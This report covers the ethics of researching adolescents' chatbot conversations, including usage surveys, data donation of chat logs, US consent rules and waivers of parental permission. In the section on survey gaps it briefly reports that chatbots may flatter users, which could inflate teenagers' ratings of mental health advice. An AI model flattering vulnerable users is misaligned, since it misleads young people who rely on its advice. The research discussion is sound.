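# Research ethics for studying how adolescents interact with conversational AI

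## Background: teenagers, chatbots and the rules for research with minors

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Some, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are general-purpose tools. Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI, are made for friendship, romance or role-play. Adolescents (people aged 13 to 17, unless a study gives its own range) use both kinds, often without telling an adult, and researchers have begun to collect the conversations to study them. The ethical questions are how researchers obtain private conversations from minors (people below the legal age of majority), whose agreement they need first, and what duties they have to the teenager and the parents, and under the law, once they have read the text. The main American rules on research with children date from 1983, and ethics committees now have to apply them to a kind of record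 that did not exist then.

### How many teenagers use chatbots, and for what

The newest national figures come from a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families and campaigns on children's online safety. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 77% of the teens had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. Among 13-year-olds, 73% had used a chatbot or companion, as had nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds, although the most popular products officially require users to be at least 13.

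NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) put these results beside a survey by the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, in which 90% of about 5,500 students had used a chatbot. The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the students attended 21 schools and districts enrolled with the charity, so the higher figure is not nationally representative.

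Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a separate survey of 1,204 young people in March 2026, has the fullest breakdown of what teenagers do with AI. It defined AI more broadly, including search-engine summaries and image generators as well as chatbots. The percentages below are shares of those who use AI at all.

| Has used AI for | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with schoolwork | 91% | 94% |
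| Entertainment or fun | 84% | 91% |
| Creating images, stories, music and the like | 77% | 74% |
| Information or advice about health or the body | 60% | 75% |
| Advice on decisions about the future | 54% | 64% |
| Practicing conversations or social skills | 40% | 50% |
| Discussing feelings or personal problems | 39% | 48% |

Teenagers use chatbots most often for schoolwork and fun, but personal uses are common and increase with age. Personal use also seems to be growing fast. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of surveyed people aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier.

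### What surveys miss

All of these numbers depend on what young people remember and choose to report. Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues point out in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (2026) that closed questions can miss motives nobody thought to ask about, and that respondents play down what they find embarrassing. They add that numerous studies of social media and other digital habits have concluded that most people cannot report their own use accurately.

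Some young people are reluctant to answer survey questions about their experiences with chatbots. In March 2026, Common Sense Media asked young chatbot users whether a chatbot had ever shown them something that was not OK or not meant for someone their age. Seventeen percent said yes and 6% preferred not to answer. Of those who said yes, 14% would not say whether they had told a trusted adult. The polling firm reached these children through their parents, who had to agree before the child could begin. Teenagers who know that a parent arranged the survey have some reason to leave things out, and the results do not show how many did.

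Differing definitions also make surveys hard to compare. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reported on a 2025 survey. In the same year, the Pew Research Center found that only 9% of teens had used Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Much of the gap probably comes from what each survey counted, since Maheux and colleagues explain that the larger figure includes teens who used a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT as a simulated companion. Researchers therefore can't infer much about how teenagers use a chatbot from which one they use.

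The most serious gap is that the chatbot's replies are missing. In the RAND survey, 92% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot called the advice somewhat or very helpful. The researchers caution that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users, which they could not check without the replies. A survey taken once also cannot establish cause and effect. The Jed Foundation found that students who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health, but Kayla Anderson, who led the work, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use adds to the distress or distressed students seek out AI.

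Maheux and colleagues observed what young people typed into AI apps. Their sample was 3,363 American users of Aura, an app that parents install to monitor a child's device. Aura has an optional keyboard that records keystrokes. Between January and September 2025, the keyboard recorded 42,355 "user-app-days", each containing everything one user typed into one AI app on one day. The team used a language model to sort the text into themes and checked its labels against human coders' labels. Sixty-two percent of user-app-days involved using AI as a tool, which fits the surveys. But 15% involved violence and 15% sexual role-play, and both themes were relatively more common among younger users. Neither theme appears in the list of uses that Common Sense Media offered its respondents.

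These percentages count days, so a few heavy users can shift them considerably. Families who pay for monitoring software may also differ from other families. The study avoided self-report, but the keyboard captured only what the user typed, so there is no record of what any chatbot said.

### The chat log as research data

A chat log is the stored text of both sides of a conversation between a user and a chatbot, with any attached files and timestamps. Psychologists have long worked with diaries, and other researchers with search histories. A chat log can serve as either, and it can also be fiction that the user and the chatbot write together. One teenager's log may contain a chemistry question, a worry about a symptom and a long romance between invented characters, with nothing to mark where one ends and the next begins. In the keystroke data, violence often occurred alongside sexual and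 romantic role-play by the same user, on the same app and day. A researcher who finds a violent sentence has to decide whether it is a plan, a fear or a line of dialogue, and may not be able to tell from the sentence alone.

Teenagers also don't write to chatbots with researchers in mind. Someone filling in a questionnaire knows that a stranger will read the answers and can skip a question, whereas someone typing to a chatbot at night hasn't considered that a stranger might read the messages. Common Sense Media found that 71% of 9- to 17-year-olds thought chatbots might use what people tell them for training, though only 24% were sure. Even a teenager who is sure of this has no particular reason to expect a psychologist to read the conversation.

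The logs also include information about other people. "Sometimes we use it for advice on friends or dating or whatever," one young person told Common Sense Media. Asking for such advice means describing the friend or the date, who has not agreed to take part in a study and will probably never hear of it. Some of the text may not be the participant's own. Among young AI users, 26% use it on a shared family device, and Maheux and colleagues could not tell when a parent or sibling was typing.

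### Principles and vocabulary

American research ethics starts from *The Belmont Report*, a statement of three principles that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published in 1979.

Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves and protecting those whose capacity to decide is limited. Immaturity counts as such a limit, but people with limited comprehension should still choose, as far as they are able, whether to take part. These two requirements can conflict over a 16-year-old's chat log, because the adult who protects the teenager may be the person the teenager was keeping the conversation from.

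Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm and to seek a reasonable balance of benefit over risk. In a chat log study, the main risk comes from disclosure, and most of the benefit later goes to other teenagers.

Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. This matters in practice here because the teenagers who most need studying may be the hardest to recruit through their parents. Surgo Health and The Jed Foundation surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24 and found that 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. Of those users, 65% said they had turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Respondents whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help were among those more likely to use it. A study that enrolls only teenagers with attentive and cooperative parents will underrepresent this group, and any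 policy based on the study will reflect that gap.

An ethics committee applies these principles to particular projects. In the United States this committee is called an institutional review board, or IRB, and it can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Much of its work depends on whether a study poses more than minimal risk. The federal definition, as reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 28.46.102 Definitions* (2025), compares the probability and magnitude of expected harm with what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations or tests. It doesn't specify whose daily life counts. Two committees could reasonably disagree about the same study, because teenagers now ordinarily type secrets to chatbots but don't ordinarily have a research team store and read them.

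Consent is the agreement of a person with the legal power to decide for themselves, normally an adult. Parental permission is a parent's or guardian's agreement that a minor may take part. Assent is the minor's own agreement. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) requires assent to be affirmative, so a child's failure to object does not count. Research with adolescents ordinarily needs both permission and assent, but a committee can grant a waiver of either requirement if the study meets certain criteria.

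Confidentiality also differs from anonymity. Participants are anonymous if researchers cannot know who they are, whereas confidentiality means that researchers know or could find out, and promise not to disclose it. People type names, schools and family events into chatbots, so a researcher who holds full logs can seldom honestly promise anonymity.

### Which research the US rules cover

The Common Rule, the basic federal policy on research with people, governs research that a federal department or agency conducts or supports (HHS, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2018). Subpart D of the HHS regulations adds protections for children in research that HHS conducts or supports, including through grants. It defines children as people who have not reached the legal age to consent to the study's procedures under the law of the place where the research happens.

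Many surveys and interviews with adults are exempt from the Common Rule's requirements. Under Subpart D, HHS does not extend that exemption to surveys and interviews with children. The exemption still covers educational tests with children and observation of their public behavior, as long as the researchers don't take part in what they observe.

The subpart also makes approval depend heavily on whether a committee judges the risk to be minimal. If the risk is no more than minimal, the committee can approve the study with assent and, usually, the permission of one parent. If the risk is higher and the study offers the child no direct benefit, the committee can approve it only if the increase in risk is minor and the study is likely to yield vital knowledge about the participants' "disorder or condition". Using a chatbot is neither a disorder nor a condition, so a general study of teenagers'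 chat logs that a committee placed above minimal risk would probably have to go to the Secretary of HHS, who must consult experts and invite public comment before allowing it. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to design such studies with minimal risk.

Much research falls outside these rules. Private information brings a study under the Common Rule only if it is identifiable, meaning that the investigator knows or may readily ascertain whose it is (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). Coverage also depends on funding. A chatbot company that studies its own users' conversations at its own expense has no federal support, so neither the Common Rule nor Subpart D binds it, even though it may hold more adolescent chat logs than all universities combined. Companies can still submit to review voluntarily or because a university partner expects it. An independent ethics committee reviewed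 the Aura keystroke study, a joint project of the company and the University of North Carolina, and waived consent.

### Secrecy

In the RAND survey, 63% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one about it. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that those who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician had nearly twice the odds of using a chatbot for such advice as those who had not.

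The main difficulty in studying chat logs is that they hold things teenagers have not told parents, doctors or survey researchers, which makes them worth collecting but also means that collecting them can do harm. A data breach could expose a teenager's sexuality or state of mind to classmates. A permission form that describes the study in too much detail could prompt a parent to demand the teenager's phone. A researcher who reads about abuse or a suicide plan may be the first adult to learn of it, and may then have to tell someone the teenager had chosen not to tell.

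## How teenagers donate their AI conversations to researchers

In a data donation, a participant obtains their own records from a platform and gives some or all of them to researchers. This is useful for studying chat logs because researchers get both sides of the conversation, which surveys and keystroke records don't provide, and they get it from a participant in that conversation who is free to refuse.

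The most detailed work with young people's chatbot conversations comes from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classified the risks young people face when they use generative AI, based partly on 344 donated conversations. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) then used 344 conversations, evidently the same ones, to build software that detects those risks. Much of the practical knowledge about collecting donated conversations comes from older social media research, especially *Instagram Data Donation* (Razi, AlSoubai and colleagues, 2022), a project that gathered private messages from people aged 13 to 21.

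### The right to a copy

Data donation depends on people's legal right to obtain their own data. *Fulfilling data access obligations* explains that Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a platform processes about them. The United Kingdom has an equivalent right. Article 20 of the GDPR adds a right to data portability, which lets people obtain the data they have provided in a machine-readable form and pass it on. Portability may cover less of a chat log than access does, because a chatbot's replies are arguably not data the user provided.

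The United States has no general equivalent. *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents* (Yap, Skeggs and colleagues, 2025) describes American law as a patchwork of state and sector rules that gives users inconsistent control. American researchers can still use the method because companies tend to offer the same download function in many countries. Razi and colleagues credit the GDPR with Instagram's download function. OpenAI's is also available far outside Europe, since *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used it to collect ChatGPT histories from people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. Where no state law guarantees access, though, a company could stop letting American teenagers export their data. The format of the export could also change without notice. Instagram altered the structure of its files several times during Razi and colleagues' project, and after a major change they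 had to take their site offline for repairs.

A ChatGPT export contains more than many users would expect. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) lists a profile file with the user's name, phone number and email address; the conversations, with timestamps and the name of the model that replied; the user's ratings of replies; and uploaded files such as images. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) shows that the conversation data also include "memory" entries, the notes that ChatGPT stores about a user for later conversations. A teenager who donates only the conversations may therefore also give researchers notes about themselves that they did not write.

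### Recruitment and agreement

The Illinois team approached parents first, through social media and local high schools. A parent had to speak fluent English and have a child aged 13 to 17 who used generative AI. On a Zoom call, a researcher explained the study's purpose, procedure, risks and benefits, and the parent agreed aloud and then confirmed by email. Only then the team wrote to the teenager, in age-appropriate language, to ask for assent. The team also recruited some young adults, who consented for themselves. Starting with parents means no researcher contacts a minor without a parent's knowledge, but it leaves out teenagers whose parents don't know they use a chatbot.

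Razi and colleagues advertised on Facebook and Instagram and contacted more than 650 organizations that serve young people. Volunteers answered screening questions, and only those who qualified received the parental permission and assent forms, which were required for anyone under 18. To qualify, volunteers had to have exchanged direct messages with at least 15 people, including at least two messages that made them or someone else feel uncomfortable or unsafe. The team also told volunteers that it would have to report suspected child abuse.

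In the United Kingdom, Yap and colleagues recruited 13- to 18-year-olds through hour-long sessions at schools. Guardians gave permission for students under 16, and older students decided for themselves. In the team's focus groups before the main study, some teenagers thought that data donation meant giving researchers their passwords, so the team recorded a demonstration of the whole process that showed exactly which data the researchers would see.

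Payment can weaken a teenager's freedom to refuse. The Illinois participants each received a $15 gift card when they finished the session. Yap and colleagues gave students vouchers whether or not they donated anything, because they thought paying according to the amount or type of data could put pressure on students. Their approach seems better for minors, even if researchers get less data.

### Exporting, choosing and uploading

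Each Illinois participant met a researcher on Zoom without their parents, to protect their privacy and limit parental influence. The researcher asked how they used AI, then asked about risky experiences that they or their friends had had, and finally asked them to share their conversations. Participants used the platform's export function if it had a working one, and otherwise saved their conversations as a web page. They could look through the material, choose the parts they were comfortable sharing and upload those to a secure university folder.

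Carefully reviewing conversations before donating them takes longer than a single session allows. A third Illinois paper, *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), reports that some donated Character.AI conversations took up to 40 minutes to read. A teenager with dozens of conversations that long will probably rely on memory or a glance at the opening lines to choose which to donate, and may share a passage they have forgotten writing.

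Donors to the Instagram project had less choice about what to upload but more influence over how it was interpreted. They uploaded the complete file, except for any nude images of minors, which the team told them to remove first. The project's website then showed them their private conversations one at a time, and they marked each as safe or unsafe. For each unsafe conversation, they picked out at least one message, gave the type and level of risk, and described their relationship with the other person. The safe conversations stayed in the dataset, so the researchers could compare them with the unsafe ones. Two research assistants also looked for risks that the donor had missed. The team counted a risk as reliable when two of the three people agreed, which meant the assistants could overrule the donor.

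Other tools filter the data before anything leaves the donor's device. Port, the open-source tool that Yap and colleagues used, works as follows:

1. The researchers write a script that specifies which information they need.
2. The student downloads their file from Instagram or TikTok and opens it on the study's web page.
3. The script runs on the student's own device, extracts the specified information and ignores the rest.
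4. The student sees the result in tables and graphs, and can delete anything they don't want to share.
5. Only what remains goes to the researchers.

This suits social media research, where researchers can answer many questions with counts and timestamps. The British team left out private messages. It also dropped a plan to examine links to the TikTok videos that students had liked, after its ethics committee warned that such links could help someone identify the students.

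Chat logs are harder to filter. A script can count messages and record when they were sent, but most of what researchers want is in the text, and Yap and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to remove every identifying detail from free text with software. A filter can still exclude the profile file and any uploaded images. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that saved adult Character.AI users' conversations to their own computers, where participants could read them and redact sensitive passages before uploading the file.

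Downloading the export leaves a readable copy of the teenager's private conversations on a device that the rest of the family may also use. A donation site run by Bielefeld University advises people to delete the original file afterward and warns that ordinary deletion may not remove it permanently. Researchers who guide a teenager through the export could also help delete the file, which should take only about two more minutes.

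After the upload, researchers remove identifying details. The Illinois team did this with software and then by hand. Some teams also cut the link between the donor and the data, which protects donors but can prevent them from withdrawing their data later. According to the consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), the team could not delete a donated ChatGPT history on request because it would no longer know whose it was.

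### How many teenagers finish

Researchers lose some participants at every step. Van Driel's *Promises & Pitfalls of Instagram Data Donations* gives the numbers for a Dutch study that began with 388 adolescents, with an average age of 14.

| Stage | Adolescents | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting sample | 388 | |
| Had parental permission | 287 | 74% |
| Said they used Instagram | 209 | 73% |
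| Gave assent | 148 | 71% |
| Donated data | 104 | 70% |
| Donated usable data | 102 | 98% |

The published article, *Promises and Pitfalls of Social Media Data Donations* (2022), counts 110 data packages from the 102 adolescents, a few of whom had more than one account.

About half of the Instagram users ended up in the data. About 30% of those who had given assent never donated, often for technical reasons. Some had lost their login details or ran into a parental lock. Others had too little space on their phone, could not find the downloaded file, or had wifi too slow to upload it. Three researchers checked the uploads and helped with problems. These losses are unlikely to be random, since a teenager with an old phone and a poor connection is less likely to finish. The share of pupils on the pre-university track rose from 26% of the starting sample to 34% of donors, and the share in preparatory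 vocational education rose from 29% to 43%, so pupils on other tracks dropped out at higher rates.

In the British study, 358 students consented at the start, and the researchers received 150 Instagram packages and 125 TikTok packages, for donation rates of 42% and 35%. Yap and colleagues report higher rates of 78.9% and 65.8%, which correspond to the 190 students who completed the final questionnaire. Another 200 students had signed up but did not go on to consent and complete the first survey. Only 58 of the participants whose ages the team recorded were under 16, which the researchers attribute to the extra work of getting parents to respond.

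An Instagram study can lose half its participants and still have a hundred left. The Illinois collection was far smaller to begin with.

### What the Illinois team collected

The 344 conversations came from ChatGPT, Character.AI, Snapchat's and Meta's chatbots, and Poe, which offers access to several chatbots. The researchers divided the conversations into 3,999 snippets, each a message and its reply. Three researchers labeled 918 snippets (23%) unsafe, a share the paper rounds to 25%.

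Two of the Illinois papers probably use the number 11 for different groups, the donors in one and the teenagers in the other. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* reports 15 recruits, of whom 11 supplied conversations. *YouthSafe* reports interviews with 15 people, of whom 11 were aged 13 to 17 and four were 18 to 21. The third paper supports this reading, because Yu and colleagues describe 253 Character.AI conversations from 11 people aged 13 to 21. If those conversations belong to the same collection and the age range describes the actual donors, at least one of the 11 donors was an adult. The three descriptions of the data collection do not break the donors down by age, so it remains unclear how much of the text teenagers wrote.

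The 11 donors gave an average of 31 conversations each, but one heavy user could have supplied much of the total. The researchers called a snippet "unsafe" if it matched at least one of 91 types of risk, including a chatbot giving relationship advice, which many parents and teenagers would not call unsafe. The largest groups involved sexual and intimate boundaries (398 snippets), undue influence and manipulation (328), and self-harm, grooming and mental health (283). A snippet could belong to more than one group. The three researchers labeled the first 15% independently and were fairly consistent, with agreement of 0.84 on whether a snippet was risky, where 1 is perfect.

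*YouthSafe* also presents a larger dataset of 12,449 snippets, 61% of them unsafe. About two-thirds of the snippets are synthetic. The team generated them with language models to cover rare risks and balance the safe and unsafe labels, so the 61% describes the training set and does not measure how often teenagers encounter unsafe content.

The Instagram project had 150 donors who passed its checks for attention, age and fake accounts. They gave 26,734 conversations containing more than 5 million messages, and flagged 2,037 of the conversations, or 7.6%, as unsafe. This figure isn't comparable with the Illinois 23%, because it counts conversations that the donors themselves found uncomfortable or unsafe, while the Illinois figure counts single exchanges that researchers judged risky. The 7.6% also isn't an estimate for young Instagram users in general, because donors had to have had at least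 two uncomfortable or unsafe experiences to join.

### What selective sharing hides

Letting teenagers choose what to share treats the conversations as theirs to disclose. It also lets them protect other people. Some of the adolescents in the British focus groups wanted to protect others' data as well as their own, and a teenager who has asked a chatbot about a friend's crisis can leave that conversation out. Having this choice probably also brings in donors who would refuse to share everything.

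The drawback is that researchers don't know what is missing. Teenagers have the most reason to withhold embarrassing, sexual or frightening conversations, which are the ones that people working on youth safety most need to understand. But donors don't withhold all of them. Zhang and colleagues also let their adult participants choose what to donate, and 68% of the donated sessions included romantic or intimate role-play, while 31% included role-play on illicit or taboo themes. The Illinois data contain hundreds of snippets about sexual boundaries and self-harm.

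Selection can also make a problem look more common than it is. The Illinois researchers asked for conversations just after asking about risky experiences, so helpful participants might well have picked conversations that illustrated their answers. The 23% could be too high or too low, and researchers can't tell which from the donated text.

Researchers can partly correct for differences between people who donate and people who don't. Of the 1,131 adults who completed a survey by Zhang and colleagues, 237 donated conversations, for which they received $20 on top of the $4 for the survey. The donors were more likely to be single, had used Character.AI for longer, confided more in chatbots and reported lower well-being. They also seem to have used Character.AI less intensively, since the paper's regression table shows that intensive users were less likely to donate, although its text states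 the opposite. The team used a statistical model to adjust for each person's likelihood of donating. They cannot adjust in this way for conversations that donors kept back, because they know nothing about them, and they name selective reporting as a limitation.

Researchers can still use selectively shared logs to show that a chatbot has responded to a minor in a particular way, as long as they know that the donor was a minor. They can also use the logs as realistic material for testing safety software, but not to estimate how often something happens. Donation software could easily record how many conversations a teenager removes, along with the month and length of each but none of the text. The teenager would have to know about this and agree to it. Researchers could then at least report what share of their conversations donors had held back.

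### Whole histories from adults

Some studies of adults ask participants for their complete conversation history. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and four European countries. Participants had to donate their complete conversation file, for which they received $5, and could donate other files for more money. The researchers never collected the profile file. They obtained 138,231 conversations containing 825,672 pairs of prompts and replies. The dataset in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* is larger, with 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people, and software began removing identifying details as soon as the files arrived.

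A complete history lets researchers follow the same person over time. Karnam and colleagues found that, as the months passed, participants raised a wider range of subjects, revealed more personal data and increasingly treated ChatGPT as a companion. A teenager's hand-picked conversations could not show such a trend, because the change might lie in what the teenager chose to share. Unlike studies that record people as they type, both kinds of donation collect messages that participants wrote before they had heard of the research, so it could not have influenced what they wrote.

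When a study requires the whole history, people can choose whether to take part but not which conversations to share. Someone who wants to keep one conversation private has to decline altogether, and *A Systematic Review on Willingness to Donate Social Media Data* identifies low willingness as the reason researchers still make little use of data donation. Karnam and colleagues also accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded casual users. Even a full export may have gaps, since users can delete conversations before requesting it.

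The Instagram project shows that some minors will share nearly all of their private messages, at least with researchers who are studying something that has already happened to them. Requiring teenagers to donate all of their chat logs or none would still be hard to justify. A 14-year-old whose parent has already agreed, and who is on a video call with a researcher and expecting a gift card, would find it hard to refuse the whole study just to keep one conversation private. It would probably be better to let teenagers remove any conversations they choose and have software on their own device tell researchers only the broad subject of each one removed. The software would have to be accurate enough to trust and small enough to run in a browser, and some teenagers would reasonably object to revealing even the subject.

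## Parental permission and when it can be waived

The Illinois team got a parent's agreement before asking any teenager to donate conversations. American research rules normally require a parent's permission for a study with minors, but they let an ethics committee waive it. Researchers who study adolescent drug use, sexual health and suicide have argued for decades about when committees should do so. In studies of chat logs, requiring permission will keep out some of the teenagers whose conversations matter most, but waiving it may mean that a stranger reads a 14-year-old's most private writing without any adult in the family knowing.

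### The four risk categories

Subpart D sorts research with children into four categories, which also determine how many parents have to agree.

| Section of 45 CFR | Risk and benefit | Who can approve the study | Parental permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.404 | No more than minimal risk | Ethics committee | One parent, if the committee finds that sufficient |
| 46.405 | More than minimal risk, with the prospect of direct benefit to the child | Ethics committee | One parent, if the committee finds that sufficient |
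| 46.406 | A minor increase over minimal risk and no direct benefit, but vital knowledge about the child's disorder or condition | Ethics committee | Both parents |
| 46.407 | Outside the other categories, but could help with a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare | Secretary of HHS | Both parents |

When both parents must give permission, HHS accepts permission from one if the other is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or if only one has legal responsibility for the child.

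Section 46.405 covers research that may directly benefit the child, and also monitoring procedures that are likely to contribute to the child's well-being. A chat log study usually offers its participants little direct benefit, but a team that read new conversations every week and stepped in when a participant seemed to be in danger could argue that its study counted as monitoring. That argument wouldn't work for a team that collected old conversations and analyzed them a year later, because nobody would read them in time to help.

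The rules don't specify whether researchers should approach the parent or the child first. HHS guidance generally recommends asking the parent first, but accepts that in some minimal-risk studies researchers could reasonably start with the child, who then takes a permission request home. In studies of chat logs, starting with the child allows a teenager who doesn't want a parent to know about a companion chatbot to decline before the parent hears of the study.

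### How a study can go ahead without a parent

Section 46.408(c) contains a waiver specifically for children. A committee can use it when a study concerns conditions, or a group of children, for which parental permission is not a reasonable requirement to protect the participants. The regulation's only example is neglected or abused children. The committee must replace parental permission with another protection, and HHS suggests appointing a child advocate or an assent monitor. The waiver must not conflict with federal, state or local law.

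The National Commission, the federal panel whose work in the 1970s led to these rules, had a broader list in mind that included research on conditions that adolescents can legally be treated for without a parent's consent, and research with "mature minors" that involves essentially minimal risk. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* notes that many states have since expanded the care that adolescents can obtain on their own, which greatly enlarges the first category.

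The general waiver in section 46.116(f) applies to adults as well as children. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a committee has to find that:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk;
2. researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
3. if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the research with the information in any other form;
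4. the waiver will not adversely affect the participants' rights and welfare; and
5. participants or their representatives will receive further information afterward, whenever appropriate.

Older guidance refers to an earlier version of this provision as 46.116(d).

A study needs to qualify under only one of the two provisions. The general waiver is available only for minimal-risk research, while the children's waiver sets no limit on risk in its text but requires a substitute for the parent, which the general waiver does not. *Waiver of Parental Permission*, from Emory University's ethics committee, describes the children's waiver as usually but not always limited to minimal-risk research such as surveys and interviews.

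The Society for Adolescent Medicine's 2003 position paper, *Guidelines for Adolescent Health Research*, acknowledges that the "practicably" standard is hard to define but suggests that committees may accept low response rates and sampling bias as evidence that a study is impracticable with parental permission. On that reading, researchers can meet the standard by showing that recruiting through parents would badly skew the sample, even if such recruitment is possible.

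Some minors need no waiver because the regulation doesn't count them as children for a particular study. If a state lets 16-year-olds consent to a treatment, they can also consent to research that consists solely of that treatment. This rule would be hard to apply to research that collects donated chat logs, because donating a chat log isn't a treatment. A chatbot's minimum age, often 13, is the company's condition for opening an account and doesn't affect the legal age for consenting to a study.

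State treatment laws may still influence whether a committee grants a waiver. A Florida State University flow chart (FSU, 2023) includes the question of whether the law lets the child make independent decisions about their health or well-being. If it doesn't, the chart treats parental permission as a reasonable requirement. A committee using the chart for a study of companion chatbots would have to decide whether telling a chatbot about depression is more like counseling or talking to a friend. Many states let minors get some mental health care on their own, which favors a waiver if the conversation is like counseling. If it is more like talking to a friend, there may be no relevant law.

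Tests of medical products come under separate rules. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted Subpart D for the research it regulates, it left out the children's waiver in 46.408(c), as the Society for Adolescent Medicine noted with regret. A company testing a therapy chatbot on teenagers as a medical device therefore could not use that waiver. However, Emory's committee notes that the FDA has since allowed waivers of consent for minimal-risk clinical investigations.

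### Is reading a chat log minimal risk?

Suppose a team wants to collect six months of conversations from 600 companion chatbot users aged 14 to 17. The logs will include romantic role-play and talk about self-harm, and the team asks its ethics committee to waive parental permission. The committee can grant the general waiver only if it finds the risk minimal, and careful committees could disagree about whether it is.

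Ethics committees may disagree about which risks belong to the study. The teenagers have already had the conversations, so the researchers did not cause any harm the chatbot did. Strode and Essack (2022), in *Parental waivers to enable adolescent participation in certain forms of health research*, recommend separating the risk a study poses from the risk in its participants' behavior. If a committee follows this advice, it will consider only the risk the research adds, chiefly from another copy of the text and another set of readers, and not how alarming the conversations are. The content still affects that added risk, because more sensitive text does more damage if it leaks.

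A small chance of serious harm is also hard to weigh. HHS tells committees to consider the nature, likelihood and seriousness of possible harms, and allows protective measures to bring a study down to minimal risk. Encrypting data and removing names make exposure less likely, but they do little to protect a teenager whose classmates recognize the story. The Society for Adolescent Medicine described disclosure from survey research as rare, and treated confidential surveys as low risk partly for that reason. A committee should hesitate to extend this reasoning to chat logs, because a leaked log contains everything a teenager wrote, which reveals much more than the ticked boxes on a questionnaire.

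Committees also have to choose what to compare a study's risk with. A chat log study can expose more about a teenager than a routine psychological examination, even though both can cover sex and self-harm, because the teenager chooses what to tell the psychologist, who normally writes a summary. Daily life is also a difficult comparison, because the chatbot company already stores the conversations but a second copy still adds risk.

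Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues (2013), in *Observational research with adolescents*, distinguish harm from discomfort. Harm is objective and results directly from a study, as when researchers fail to protect the data, while discomfort is subjective and momentary. Rereading an old role-play before donating it may embarrass one 15-year-old and remind another of a painful time. The regulation counts discomfort as well as harm, so a committee has to estimate how often rereading would bring back painful memories.

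Ethics committees disagreed long before chatbots existed. Ruiz-Canela and colleagues cite an American survey in which committees interpreted the same federal regulation very differently, even in scenarios involving emancipated or mature minors.

Even if the 600-person study were found to be minimal risk, the team would still have to show that it was impracticable with parental permission. The Illinois project is evidence for both sides, because it collected chat logs with parents' agreement but ended up with 11 donors. The children's waiver would be hard to justify for a general sample of teenagers, most of whom have parents who can reasonably protect them. It would be much easier to justify if the team were recruiting teenagers who have asked a chatbot about violence at home, or about a sexuality they have hidden from their family.

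### The adolescent health case for waivers

The Society for Adolescent Health and Medicine (SAHM), formerly the Society for Adolescent Medicine, holds in its current position paper, announced in SAHM (2025), that the weight of scientific evidence places the capacity to consent to research at age 14. This finding is relevant to assent as well as waivers. The society's 2003 paper had already described the abilities of people aged 14 and over as close to those of adults. It recommended allowing the adolescent's own consent to replace parental permission in low-risk research, such as confidential surveys, and assessing each person's capacity individually in riskier studies.

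The 2025 statement also says that when a teenager decides alone, researchers should have procedures to find out whether the teenager wants advice from a parent or another trusted adult, and to support them in getting it. This is sensible. Strode and Essack cite research in South Africa and the United States in which most adolescents said they would still want to talk to someone about a study that didn't require parental permission.

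Justice is also part of the argument in both papers. Adolescents as a group lose out when researchers exclude them from studies, and a parental permission requirement can exclude those with the most to gain. It can also endanger participants. Ruiz-Canela and colleagues describe a study of street youth in which a committee waived permission even for those who still lived at home, because discussing the study with caregivers could have worsened existing conflict over what the young people did on the street.

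Ruiz-Canela and colleagues turned these considerations into a decision tree for observational research. In outline, it works as follows:

1. If the risk of harm is more than minimal, researchers should normally obtain parental permission.
2. If the risk is minimal and the study concerns something adolescents can legally decide for themselves, an alternative to permission is acceptable, unless the topic or the adolescents' legal autonomy is controversial.
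3. If asking the parents would itself increase the risk, as it might for an abused child, the committee can waive permission.
4. In the remaining cases, the committee judges the likely discomfort. If it is low, an alternative is again acceptable.
5. If discomfort is likely to be high, the answer depends on where recruitment happens. In a school, where parents are easy to reach, they should give active permission. On the street or online, the researchers should find another way to do the study.

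The tree is useful because committees that follow it must consider whether contacting parents could do harm, which a standard application form may not require. For chat logs, though, the result depends almost entirely on the first step. Ruiz-Canela and colleagues usually regard a study as minimal risk if it is anonymous or meets data security standards, an assumption that suits questionnaires better than transcripts. A committee that accepted this assumption for chat logs would probably allow a waiver for teenagers recruited online, because discomfort counts as low under the tree when a study concerns things participants already do where researchers recruit them.

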